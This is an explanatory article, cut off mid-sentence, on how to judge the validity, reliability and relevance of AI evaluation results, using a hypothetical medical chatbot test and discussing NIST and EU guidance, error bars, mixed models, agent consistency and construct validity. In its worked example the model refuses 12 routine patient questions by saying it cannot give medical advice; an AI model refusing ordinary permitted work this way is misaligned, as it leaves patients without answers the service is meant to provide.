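# Checking the validity and reliability of AI measurement results, and the role of expert judgement

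## What makes an AI test result valid, reliable and relevant?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. Evaluators give the system a set of tasks, grade what it produces and report a score, a rating or a written finding. Developers use these results to decide whether a model needs more safeguards before release, and hospitals, firms and government offices use them to decide whether to buy it. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write answers or computer code on request.

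How much people can conclude from an AI test result depends on its validity, reliability and relevance. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation of the result. Reliability is the degree to which repeating the measurement gives the same result. Relevance is whether the result bears on the decision at hand and on the setting where people will use the system. All three concern the whole measurement approach, from the choice of what to measure to the final analysis.

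### One test from start to finish

Suppose a health service is considering using a language model to answer questions in its patient app. Doctors write 200 questions like those patients send, with notes on what an acceptable answer must contain. The model answers each question once, and a grader, either a doctor or a second language model, marks each answer acceptable or not. The model gets 160 answers marked acceptable, or 80%, and the health service concludes that it gives sound medical advice 80% of the time. Most real evaluations follow the same steps, and something different can go wrong at each.

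The construct is the property that evaluators set out to measure, here the ability to give sound medical advice to the public. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. (The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, joins nine countries and the European Union.) The guide recommends that evaluators first decide why they are testing, then define the construct precisely, state what it leaves out, and measure any components separately. Giving sound medical advice has at least two components, knowing medicine and spotting emergencies. Suppose 40 of the 200 questions describe emergencies, where a bad answer could kill someone, and the model handles 20 of those and 140 of the other 160. Its overall score is still 80%, but it scores 87.5% on the routine questions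 and 50% on the emergencies.

The items, or individual questions, should cover the range of what patients ask, in the form in which patients ask it. Multiple-choice exam questions are easy to grade, but patients don't supply four possible answers with their questions. The difficulty should also suit the test's purpose. Evaluators call a test saturated when the top models all score so high that it no longer tells them apart or rules anything out. The questions should not be in the model's training data either. If 50 of the 200 were, and the model got all 50 right, its score on the rest would be 110 out of 150, or 73%. Evaluators call this overlap contamination, and the International Network suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce it.

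A trial is one attempt at an item. Evaluators must decide how many trials the model gets, what instructions come with each question and whether the model may search the web, and small choices can change the score. Suppose 12 of the 40 failures were refusals, in which the model replied that it could not give medical advice. A different opening instruction might turn all 12 into acceptable answers and raise the score to 86%. The right figure depends on the purpose of the test. Evaluators who want to measure a model's best performance adjust prompts, tools and settings to draw it out, a practice called capability elicitation. The health service mostly wants to know how the model will behave under the instructions in its own app. Evaluators who do too little elicitation miss abilities that the model has, and those who tune too closely to the test get a score that the model would not match on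 new questions.

Suppose that a language model (an AI grader) then grades the answers, and passes 10 that a panel of doctors would have failed, with no errors the other way. The doctors' own figure would be 75%. The International Network tells evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that the decision to automate grading pulls evaluators towards constructs that a machine can score. For example, a machine can easily check whether an answer names the right drug, but checking whether a frightened parent would understand the answer is much harder to automate, so it may be left out of the test unnoticed.

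The score of 80%, or 160 correct answers out of 200, can be an estimate of two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is the model's expected performance on these 200 questions. Generalized accuracy is its expected performance on the wider population of questions for which the 200 serve as a sample. The health service cares about generalized accuracy because its patients will send in other questions, but the score is a less certain estimate of that quantity. A complete measurement result therefore includes both the 80% and how far it could be off.

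The last step is to check what the result is claimed to show. Almost by definition, the test supports the claim that the model gave acceptable answers to 160 of these questions, on one trial each, according to this grader. The claim that "the model gives sound medical advice four times in five" adds assumptions about the construct and the sample. The claim that "the model is safe for patients" adds many more, including assumptions about how harmful the other 40 answers were and what patients do with the advice. The network's guide does not cover the interpretation of results, so an evaluator who follows it exactly will have a well-made score but must still work out which claims it supports.

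### Reliable without being valid, valid without being relevant

Validity depends on how a score is interpreted, so the same 160 out of 200 can be good evidence for the narrow claim and poor evidence for the broad one. Evaluators distinguish several kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. External validity is whether a result holds outside the test conditions.

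Reliability is necessary for validity but far from sufficient. In a multiple-choice version of the medical test, the correct option might usually be the longest because the doctors worded it precisely. A model that always picked the longest option might then score 80% today, 80% next week and 80% with a different team running the test. That result would be reliable but worthless as evidence about medical advice. An unreliable result, however, cannot be valid. If three runs gave 65%, 90% and 78%, an interpretation based on any one of them would have little support.

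Even if the test measures medical advice well for adults who write in English, a service planning a helpline for parents of small children learns little from it. The test covers the wrong setting, and one could equally say that its external validity is in doubt. A result can also be irrelevant when its external validity is excellent. The 80% may hold up in daily use, but it does not help the health service's board if the board needs to know whether the model leaks patient records.

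### Two meanings of "reliable"

Official texts use "reliable" to describe both tests and the systems being tested. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, does so within a single framework. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) lists "valid and reliable" first among the characteristics of trustworthy AI systems. *Measure*, part of the online playbook that accompanies the framework, uses the word for tests, stating that the development of trustworthy AI depends on "reliable measurements and evaluations". Later on the same page, *Measure* applies the word to the system again, in notes on whether a system is performing within its limits.

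It is clearer to use "reliability" for measurements and "consistency" for how far an AI system behaves the same way when given the same task again. A measurement can be reliable even when the system is inconsistent. Suppose two models both score 80% on the medical test. The first gives acceptable answers to the same 160 questions on every attempt and fails the other 40. The second has an 80% chance of answering any question acceptably on each attempt, so a patient who asks it the same question twice may get good advice and then bad advice. Both models would score near 80% on repeated runs of the test, so the measurement is fairly reliable in both cases. Evaluators who care about the difference in consistency need to run several trials per question.

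A measurement can also be unreliable when the system is consistent. If two doctors with different standards mark the same 200 answers, one might pass 160 and the other 140. This gap of ten percentage points comes entirely from the grading.

### What NIST asks for

The NIST framework is voluntary and applies to organisations of any size that design, build or use AI. It has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), each with numbered items. Four items under "measure" deal with who should have a say in measurement.

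NIST's MEASURE 1.3 calls for regular assessments to involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors", so a company can meet this item using only such staff. Domain experts, users, outsiders and affected communities are consulted "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the organisation decides how much outside expertise it needs. NIST also suggests that organisations use separate testing teams and check that those teams have the independence and resources to do the work.

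The other three items fit the medical example closely:

- **MEASURE 4.1** concerns methods. The health service would connect its measurement approach to the app where patients will meet the model, consult doctors and other end users about it, and document the approach.
- **MEASURE 4.2** concerns results. Doctors and other relevant people would give input on the 80%, in order to validate whether the model "is performing consistently as intended".
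- **MEASURE 4.3** concerns change. The service would identify and document measurable improvements or declines, drawing on consultations and on data from actual use.

The suggested actions under MEASURE 4.1 are more demanding than the item itself. NIST wants end users to be able to share their doubts openly, the feedback process to control for the biases of interviewers and users, and organisations to measure how well the process works. This treats expert opinion as a kind of data with errors, which seems right. But neither the four items nor the suggested actions for 1.3, 4.1 and 4.2 specify who counts as a domain expert, how many an organisation should consult, what it should do when they disagree, or how it should weigh their input against a score. Suppose that three doctors read the model's answers and two of them conclude that it is unfit for patients, despite the 80% score. The service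 should take their view into account and document the result, but it has to decide whether that view overrides the score or is only noted alongside it.

NIST is now replacing this framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the agency's current term for the field. The diagram with the announcement still shows the four functions. The MEASURE items described here are from version 1.0, and NIST will update the playbook only after revising the framework.

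### What the EU Code asks for

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 gives them one way to show that they comply. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to a limited number of providers of the most advanced models. The Code therefore applies to far fewer organisations than the NIST framework, but those that sign it take on commitments.

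Appendix 3 of the safety chapter covers model evaluations. Signatories must ensure internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, a requirement that the International Network also brings to evaluators' attention. The Code's glossary defines the three terms:

| Term | Meaning in the Code | Examples of how a signatory may show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results are as accurate as scientifically possible within the test setting, and free of methodological flaws that could undermine them | Large enough samples, statistical power, keeping test data out of training, re-running under varied conditions, reporting agreement between human annotators |
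| External validity | Results are calibrated well enough to stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test | Documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world |
| Reproducibility | The same data, code and conditions give consistent results, so that others can check them | Peer review, reproduction by independent parties, giving the data and code securely to the EU's AI Office |

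Reliability has no row of its own. Part of it falls under reproducibility and part under internal validity, where the glossary mentions repeated runs. Construct validity has no entry either, which is the more serious gap. The longest-option test would easily pass on reproducibility. A critic could still object to its internal validity, because the glossary's examples include "mitigating spurious correlation". But Appendix 3 does not require signatories to name a construct and argue that the tasks represent it.

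The Code is much more specific than NIST about the people who do the testing. Its indicative qualifications for evaluation teams include a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, authorship of an established evaluation method, and three years' work in the field. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar in safety to one already assessed, or the signatory looks for qualified evaluators and finds none.

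The Code sets no minimum for sample size or agreement between annotators, and no limit on how far test conditions may differ from real ones. It lists expert interviews and panels among the ways to gather information about a risk, but does not specify what happens when a panel's judgement conflicts with the test scores. The closest provision requires signatories to add an "appropriate" safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments, but the Code gives no figure for it.

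### Three jobs for experts

A phrase like "informed by domain experts" can cover three different jobs, and doctors could do any of them in the medical test.

Doctors can design the test by deciding what counts as sound advice, writing the 200 questions and setting out what an acceptable answer contains. A mistake in the design affects every model that takes the test, and careful grading afterwards will not fix it.

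Doctors can score the outputs, either by marking all 200 answers or by checking a sample of an AI grader's marks. Scoring errors are comparatively easy to expose, because a second doctor can mark the same answers without seeing the first doctor's marks. How closely the two sets of marks match is called inter-rater agreement.

They can also interpret the result, by reading the score together with the failures and judging what both mean for the decision. The 40 unacceptable answers might all have left out a reminder to book a follow-up appointment, or they might include six missed heart attacks. The score is 80% either way, and recognising the difference takes medical knowledge. This judgement is the hardest of the three to check, since there may be nothing to compare it with until patients have used the system for some time.

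MEASURE 4.1 is mainly about design and MEASURE 4.2 about interpretation, while the Code's mention of agreement between annotators is about scoring. An organisation that satisfies one of these can easily assume it has dealt with "expert input" as a whole. If it gives all three jobs to the same few doctors, they will probably miss the same things when interpreting the results as they did when writing the questions. Competence in one job is also weak evidence of competence in another. For example, two doctors may agree on nearly all of the 200 marks and both be wrong about whether the model belongs in the app.

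## How is the reliability of a score checked statistically?

If the health service ran its medical test a second time, the score would probably not be exactly 80%. The doctors might write a different 200 questions. The model might answer the same question well one time and badly the next, because language models choose their words partly at random. The questions might come with a slightly different instruction, or a different grader might mark the answers. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats all of these as sources of error and estimates how much each contributes on real tests.

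Evaluators express random variation as a standard error, which is roughly how far a score typically lands from the true figure. A range of 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score is a 95% confidence interval. If evaluators repeated the evaluation many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure. The interval's width depends on what they would allow to change between repetitions, and evaluators often publish error bars without stating this.

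### One score, two standard errors

The basic calculation, which Miller (2024) sets out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score (the average squared distance from the mean) into two parts. Between-item variance measures how much the model's chance of success differs from question to question, and within-item variance measures how much its result on the same question differs from trial to trial. Suppose the health service finds a between-item variance of 0.10 and a within-item variance of 0.06. The total is 0.16, as it is for any pass-or-fail test with 80% accuracy (0.80 × 0.20).

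Generalized accuracy concerns the wider population of questions, so both parts count. With n questions and k trials on each:

squared standard error = 0.10/n + 0.06/(nk)

For 200 questions and one trial each, the variance is 0.0005 + 0.0003 = 0.0008, which gives a standard error of 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. Benchmark accuracy concerns only these 200 questions, so the choice of questions adds no uncertainty and the 0.10/n term is omitted.

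| Trials per question | Standard error, generalized accuracy | Standard error, benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 points | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Unlimited | 2.2 points | 0 |

After five trials per question, the health service could correctly report 80% give or take 1.5 points for these questions, or 80% give or take 4.6 points for questions like them. It needs the wider interval for its app.

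Some well-known tests publish only the narrow interval. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that AI systems carry out by typing commands into a computer, bases its error bars on reruns of the same tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this incorrect because most people who read a score care about the underlying ability. Wang allows exceptions, such as a driving theory test whose questions are all public. When Messing reanalysed the Terminal-Bench results, the published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once the intervals also reflected the choice of tasks and of the software around the model, they overlapped for all 16.

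Evaluators can calculate the standard error from raw data by working out the share of passes for each question and taking the ordinary standard error of those 200 shares, which gives the 2.4 points. Miller warns against treating all 1,000 answers as independent. That would give only 1.3 points, because it ignores that the five answers to each question share its difficulty. A test with 1,000 different questions and one trial on each would have a standard error of 1.3 points for the same number of model runs, but doctors would have to write another 800 questions.

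Repeating questions helps more with an erratic model than with a steady one. Of the two models that both score 80%, the steady one passes the same 160 questions every time, while the erratic one has an 80% chance of passing each question. With one trial per question, both have a standard error of 2.8 points for generalized accuracy. Five trials reduce the erratic model's standard error to 1.3 points but leave the steady model's at 2.8, because its results are the same in every trial.

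Evaluators can also try to remove the within-item variance by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. Miller advises against this unless they want to study the model at that setting. In one of his examples, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. At temperature zero, the model always passes the questions where its chance was above one half and always fails those where it was below. The between-item variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance stays at 1/4, but extra trials can no longer reduce any of it. Messing also cites work in which accuracy at temperature zero still varied between runs, with a standard deviation of up to nine points.

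### Prompt wording and the grader

The formula so far omits variation from wording and grading, which adding questions does not reduce. Suppose that equally sensible versions of the instruction give scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. If evaluators use only one version, the squared standard error grows by 0.02², or 0.0004. With five trials per question, the standard error rises from 2.4 to 3.1 points. Using ten times as many questions would lower it only to 2.1, whereas the original formula would give 0.7. Keeping the original questions but using a different wording for each of the five trials would lower it from 3.1 to 2.5.

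Whether this term belongs in the sum depends on the claim. If the health service's app always uses the same instruction, other wordings are irrelevant to the service, but they matter to anyone who wants to say how good the model is in general.

These effects vary widely in size. Messing examined part of AILuminate, a safety test in which AI graders judge whether responses are harmful. The choice among three graders accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between them about particular responses accounted for another 17%. Wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of a grader, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and wording for under 3%. Messing excluded one version of the MMLU instruction because it left out the request to answer with a letter and so was not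 equivalent to the others. Many responses to that version were cut short, and counting them as wrong would have raised the share due to wording to 70%.

In Messing's safety and political-ideology examples, conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. When one AI grader and one prompt are used for all the scoring, more data can make a confidence interval less likely to contain the average across all graders and prompts, because the interval narrows around the score for that one grader and prompt. Messing simulated this using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. With 2,000 comparisons, the nominal 95% intervals contained the average only 78% of the time.

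Three graders give only a weak estimate of how much graders in general differ, and Messing accepts that the corrected intervals are too wide for anyone interested only in those three. The practical advice is still sound, which is for evaluators to run a small pilot that combines several wordings and graders, find the largest source of variation, and spend their budget there. For the safety test, Messing projected that three prompts and three graders would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the usual design. Five prompts and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much for a further 5%. None of this shows which grader is right, a question that also arises with human raters.

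### Comparing two models

Suppose a rival model passes 172 of the same 200 questions, or 86%, on one trial each. If evaluators treat the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 3.7 points. The interval for the rival's 6-point lead runs from about −1 to 13, so the rival may not be better.

A paired comparison looks at the two models question by question. Suppose both pass 156 questions, both fail 24, the rival alone passes 16, and the original model alone passes 4. Only the last 20 questions separate the models, and the standard error of the difference falls to 2.2 points. The interval now runs from about 2 to 10 points, so the rival's lead is unlikely to be luck.

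Pairing two models' results question by question gives a more precise estimate of the difference between their scores, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. In Miller's notation, the variance of the difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), where the covariance measures how much the two models' results vary together. A positive covariance therefore reduces the variance. Evaluators don't have to run anything extra, but they need the results for each question, and many published reports give only totals.

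Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired difference usually varied more from run to run than with the choice of questions, so pairing and repeated trials work well together. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison at about 50% accuracy can detect only differences of 11 points or more. Either pairing or averaging over repeated trials lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. Wang's data come only from tests that mark answers right or wrong, so the pattern may not hold for ratings of style or safety.

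Before running a test, evaluators can calculate the smallest difference between models that it is likely to detect. Miller gives an example with 198 questions, where evaluators want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The smallest difference they can expect to detect is 13.2 points with one trial per question and 7.5 points with ten. On slightly different assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions. A 200-question medical test is therefore good at distinguishing a strong model from a weak one but rather poor at choosing between two strong ones.

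### Questions that share a source

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent draws. Suppose the doctors wrote 40 patient cases and asked five questions about each. A model that misreads a case may get all five wrong, so the 200 questions carry less information than 200 independent ones would. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 2.2. The one-trial standard error rises from 2.8 to 4.2 points, about the same as for a test with 91 independent questions.

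Allowing for questions that are grouped together can greatly increase a score's standard error. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error was three times as large.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how a score's reliability changes when test problems share templates. The study used GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school maths problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and recorded how much a small model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% confidence intervals were about as wide as with 100, and they contained the true score only about half the time.

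The survey formula corrects most of this underestimate. The correlation within templates was 0.74, so the standard error should be multiplied by the square root of 1 + 9 × 0.74, or 2.77. That turns an ordinary standard error of 3.4 points into 9.4, close to the 9.2 that Qiu observed. However, the formula requires an estimate of the correlation, which a test with very few sources is too limited to provide. When Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from a single software project and estimated the uncertainty from those tasks alone, none of the resulting intervals contained the true score. The correlation can instead be estimated from other models' earlier results on the same test.

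### Small tests and perfect scores

The multiplier of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve. An average score roughly follows this distribution when there are enough independent questions, but not when there are few questions or the score is near 0 or 100%.

Suppose a model handles all 20 emergencies in a short test. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(1.00 × 0.00/20), which is zero, wrongly implying that 20 successes prove the model never fails. If it handles 19, the 95% confidence interval runs from 85% to 105%, although accuracy can't exceed 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show both problems on a real 20-question test of how models use software tools. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using the bell curve to calculate these intervals. In their simulations, intervals that should have contained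 the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and did worse with fewer.

They recommend two replacements for a simple pass-or-fail test. The first, the Wilson interval, includes every true accuracy at which the observed score would be unsurprising, given the standard error that accuracy implies. It runs from 84% to 100% for a score of 20 out of 20, and from 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20. The second is a Bayesian interval. Evaluators start by treating every accuracy as equally likely, update on the results, and take the middle 95% of the resulting distribution. This interval also starts at 84% for 20 out of 20.

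Miller recommends the bell-curve formula for calculating intervals, and Bowyer and colleagues disagree, but the choice matters mainly for small tests and subgroups. For a score of 160 out of 200, the bell-curve formula gives an interval of 74.5% to 85.5%, and Wilson's gives 73.9% to 85.0%. The choice is harder when the data are both few and grouped. In simulations of such data, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals that contained the true figure as often as they should. When a failure is rare and serious, even a correct interval may be too wide to support a conclusion.

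### The statistical model in NIST AI 800-3

NIST published a more ambitious approach in February 2026 as AI 800-3. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, formally defined benchmark and generalized accuracy and tested 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). They analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, or GLMMs, which other fields have used for decades. A simple GLMM for a pass-or-fail test works like this:

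1. Each language model has an unknown ability, and each question has an unknown difficulty. The abilities are separate numbers to estimate. The difficulties are "random effects", meaning that the analyst treats them as draws from a bell curve whose width the data determine.
2. Ability minus difficulty gives the log-odds of a pass, the logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. Log-odds can take any value, so adding and subtracting them never produces a probability below 0 or above 100%.
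3. A computer finds the abilities, and the spread of difficulties, that best account for the passes and failures of all the models on all the questions.
4. To get a model's generalized accuracy, the analyst averages its chance of passing over the whole range of difficulties.

The averaging in step 4 matters because probability does not rise in a straight line with log-odds. A model whose log-odds of passing are 2 on a typical question, 0 on a hard one and 4 on an easy one has an 88%, 50% and 98% chance of passing them. The average is 79%, well below the 88% for the typical question.

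NIST reports that generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. In its comparison on GPQA-Diamond, the usual standard error formula (the standard deviation divided by √n) gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but much too wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions even when evaluators can't say which would do better on similar ones.

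A GLMM also shows how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between questions and how much from repeated trials of the same question. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. Repeated trials of the same question gave more consistent results on the penguin task, but results varied more from one question to another. Extra trials would therefore improve the reliability of the fallacies score more than that of the penguins score, while extra questions would help the penguins score more.

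GPQA-Diamond's question writers labelled each question by level, from hard undergraduate to expert, but the typical estimated difficulty for the 22 models was nearly the same at every level. NIST suggests that different questions are hard for people and for language models, or that the labels are inaccurate even for people. Results from models alone can't show which explanation is right. In either case, an evaluator who uses experts' labels to balance a test's difficulty may not be balancing it for models.

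A GLMM gets its extra precision by making extra assumptions. The simple version above assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve, that a question that is hard for one model is equally hard for all of them, and that questions don't come in groups. NIST says that GLMMs give evaluators some ways to check such assumptions, and that failed checks can expose problems in a benchmark. But no check on the scores can show that the questions resemble a random sample from the population that evaluators care about. So a GLMM is most useful when many models have been tested on the same questions and someone can examine how well the GLMM fits. For a single model on 200 questions, the short formula with several trials per question gives most of the benefit.

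### Repeated runs of AI agents

Evaluators average out within-item variance to reduce the standard error, but this variance may be the main concern for the person using the system, especially with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. The International Network's guide does not cover tests of agents and refers evaluators to other sources, including work by a group at Princeton University.

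In that work, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An earlier version covered 14. By "reliability" they mean the behaviour of agents. They used two tests: GAIA, with 165 research and file-handling tasks, and τ-bench, in which an agent serves airline customers. Their twelve measures fall into four groups:

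| Group | What the measures capture | How the researchers obtained them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, mix of actions, order of actions and cost | Five runs of each task under the same conditions |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Faults at a 20% rate, altered interfaces, five paraphrases of each task |
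| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher on successes than on failures (discrimination), and a score that combines both | The agent rates its own confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how serious the violations are | A language model reviews the record of each run |

To score consistency of outcome, the researchers take the agent's success rate on a task, double it, subtract one and square the result. They then average over tasks. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task that it passes four times in five scores 0.36. This is within-item variance in another form. With many runs, the score equals one minus four times that variance, so the medical model's 0.06 would give 0.76. The steady model would score 1 and the erratic one 0.36. With only five runs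 the formula is too generous, and the erratic model would average about 0.49. Scores from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable. (Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for spotting a mistake in the calculation as an earlier version stated it.)

They found that consistency lagged behind accuracy. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, while an overall score that averages consistency, robustness and predictability rose only a little. That score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool faults well, but some did worse when the researchers reworded the request. Calibration, however, improved noticeably in recent models.

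Rabanser and colleagues accept that this problem would disappear at perfect accuracy, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but they say current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. Consistency therefore still matters, because an agent that fails the same 10% of tasks every time is much easier to manage than one that fails a different 10% on each run.

Their evidence also has limits. They ran each test with a single set of agent software, and the newest models date from mid-2026. The τ-bench results rest on only 26 tasks, so an accuracy of 80% from one run has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The broad trend across 15 models is more trustworthy than the ranking of any two of them.

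The researchers used 26 of the original 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in the other 24. Those errors distort calibration scores in particular. An agent that says it is 90% confident on each of 100 tasks and solves 90 of them is perfectly calibrated. If the answer key is wrong for 20 of the tasks it solved, its recorded success rate falls to 70%, and it looks overconfident by 20 percentage points. Consistency scores may be unaffected, because an agent that gives the same right answer five times is marked wrong all five times. The results fit this explanation. With the faulty tasks removed, predictability improved for almost every agent, while consistency and robustness showed no dependable gain.

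Members of the group took these findings to NIST. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* had invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft guide to running automated benchmarks. The draft presented the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement and that nobody should present a single run as proof of a reliable capability. Evaluators who want only an average may still do better to spend their budget on new questions. The case for repeated runs is strongest when people will depend on the system to act alone.

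According to the comment, faulty benchmarks can distort measures such as calibration more severely than accuracy. This claim goes slightly further than the published results, in which accuracy also rose significantly after the faulty tasks were removed.

### What no error bar can show

A wrong answer key is a systematic error, one that shifts the score in the same direction every time. Standard errors measure how much results vary, so they don't reflect errors that every repetition shares.

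The lenient AI grader on the medical test, which raised the score from the doctors' 75% to 80%, has the same kind of effect. Adding questions makes the score more precise but no more accurate, because the grader is still lenient. With 200 questions, the interval runs from 74.5% to 85.5% and barely includes the doctors' figure. If the health service expanded the test to 20,000 questions and kept the grader, the interval would shrink to between 79.4% and 80.6%, and the doctors' figure would be far outside it.

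Test questions that leaked into the training data would raise the score on every run in the same way. Leaving part of the construct out of the questions causes a similar problem. Messing gives the example of a toxicity test with no coded hate speech, whose results would be precise but incomplete. Finding these errors takes evidence from outside the scores. For example, doctors can re-mark a sample of the answers or check the answer key.

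## How can you tell whether a test measures what it claims to measure?

Evaluators can't detect a lenient grader or a faulty answer key from scores alone, so they have to work out what else should be true if the test measures its construct, and then check. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued for this approach in 1955. They were concerned with traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly, so there is no true value to compare a test score with. A psychologist can still predict that people will score higher just before an operation than on holiday, and that their scores will roughly match what close friends report. If those predictions fail, either the test or the theory behind it is wrong. "Reasoning" and "sound medical advice" are also constructs that nobody can observe directly.

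Samuel Messick, another psychologist, later stressed the need to validate how people interpret and use a score. He described two basic ways a test can fail. It can leave out part of the construct, or its scores can depend on something unrelated to it. The medical test would fail in the first way if it had no questions from frightened parents, and in the second if the grader gave higher marks for long answers.

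The measurement researcher Michael Kane turned these ideas into a procedure. Evaluators write down each step from the score to the claim, name the assumption behind it, and look hardest at the weakest one. For the claim that the model is good enough for the health service's app, the argument has four steps:

| Step | Assumption | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| From the answers to a score | The grader passes what good doctors would pass | The AI grader is lenient |
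| From the score to other questions of the same kind | The 200 questions resemble the rest | The doctors wrote up the cases they found interesting |
| From those questions to medical skill | The questions cover the skill, and the model needs it to pass | The longest option is usually right |
| From medical skill to a decision | This level of skill is enough for this app | The 40 failures include missed heart attacks |

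Error bars help mainly with the second step, and strength in one step can't make up for weakness in another.

### Four kinds of evidence

**Content** evidence shows how much of the claimed ability a test covers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a maths exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it would do with larger numbers, which are hard for language models.

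The health service could check the test's content by having doctors sort 500 real patient messages by type and comparing the mix with the test's. If emergencies make up 2% of real messages but 20% of the test, reweighting the model's scores on routine questions (87.5%) and emergencies (50%) gives 0.98 × 87.5 + 0.02 × 50, or about 87%. But frequency may not be the right weighting, because bad advice in an emergency can kill. Someone has to decide how much emergencies should count, because the data don't determine it.

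Evidence about the **response process** shows how the model arrives at its answers. On a multiple-choice test, evaluators can delete the question and show the model only the four options. A model guessing at random should get about 25%. If it gets 60%, the options contain clues to the answers. Evaluators can also shuffle the options, change details that shouldn't matter, or read the transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and did. They must still judge which shortcuts are illegitimate. A model that names the right illness from a patient's age and one symptom may be guessing, or it may be using the same statistical knowledge as an experienced doctor.

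**Convergent** evidence shows that a test's scores agree with those from other tests of the same construct, and **discriminant** evidence shows that they don't agree too closely with scores from tests of different constructs. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 that researchers check both together by measuring several traits with several methods. Suppose the health service has scores for 30 models on its own free-text test, on a multiple-choice medical exam, and on a letter-writing test that uses the same AI grader as the free-text test. If the free-text scores mainly reflect medical skill, they should correlate more strongly with the exam scores than with the letter-writing scores. If they correlate at 0.55 with the exam and 0.80 with the letter-writing test, the grader is probably rewarding good prose.

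**Criterion** evidence compares scores with an outcome people already care about. The health service could run a small pilot in which doctors follow up on advice from several models, then check whether the test ranks the models in the same order as the pilot does. Whether a result transfers to daily use is a larger question. The choice of outcome also needs justifying, because patients' ratings may favour reassuring advice over correct advice, and the number of return visits depends partly on who can get an appointment.

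### Putting a number on construct validity

Convergent and discriminant evidence consists of correlations, so researchers have tried to use it to measure construct validity. Bean and colleagues mention factor analysis, a way to look for a few underlying abilities that would explain many models' scores on many tests.

In the simplest version, each model has one underlying ability, and its score on a test is that ability multiplied by a number called the loading, plus an error. With standardised scores and unrelated errors, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Three tests are then enough to work out all the loadings:

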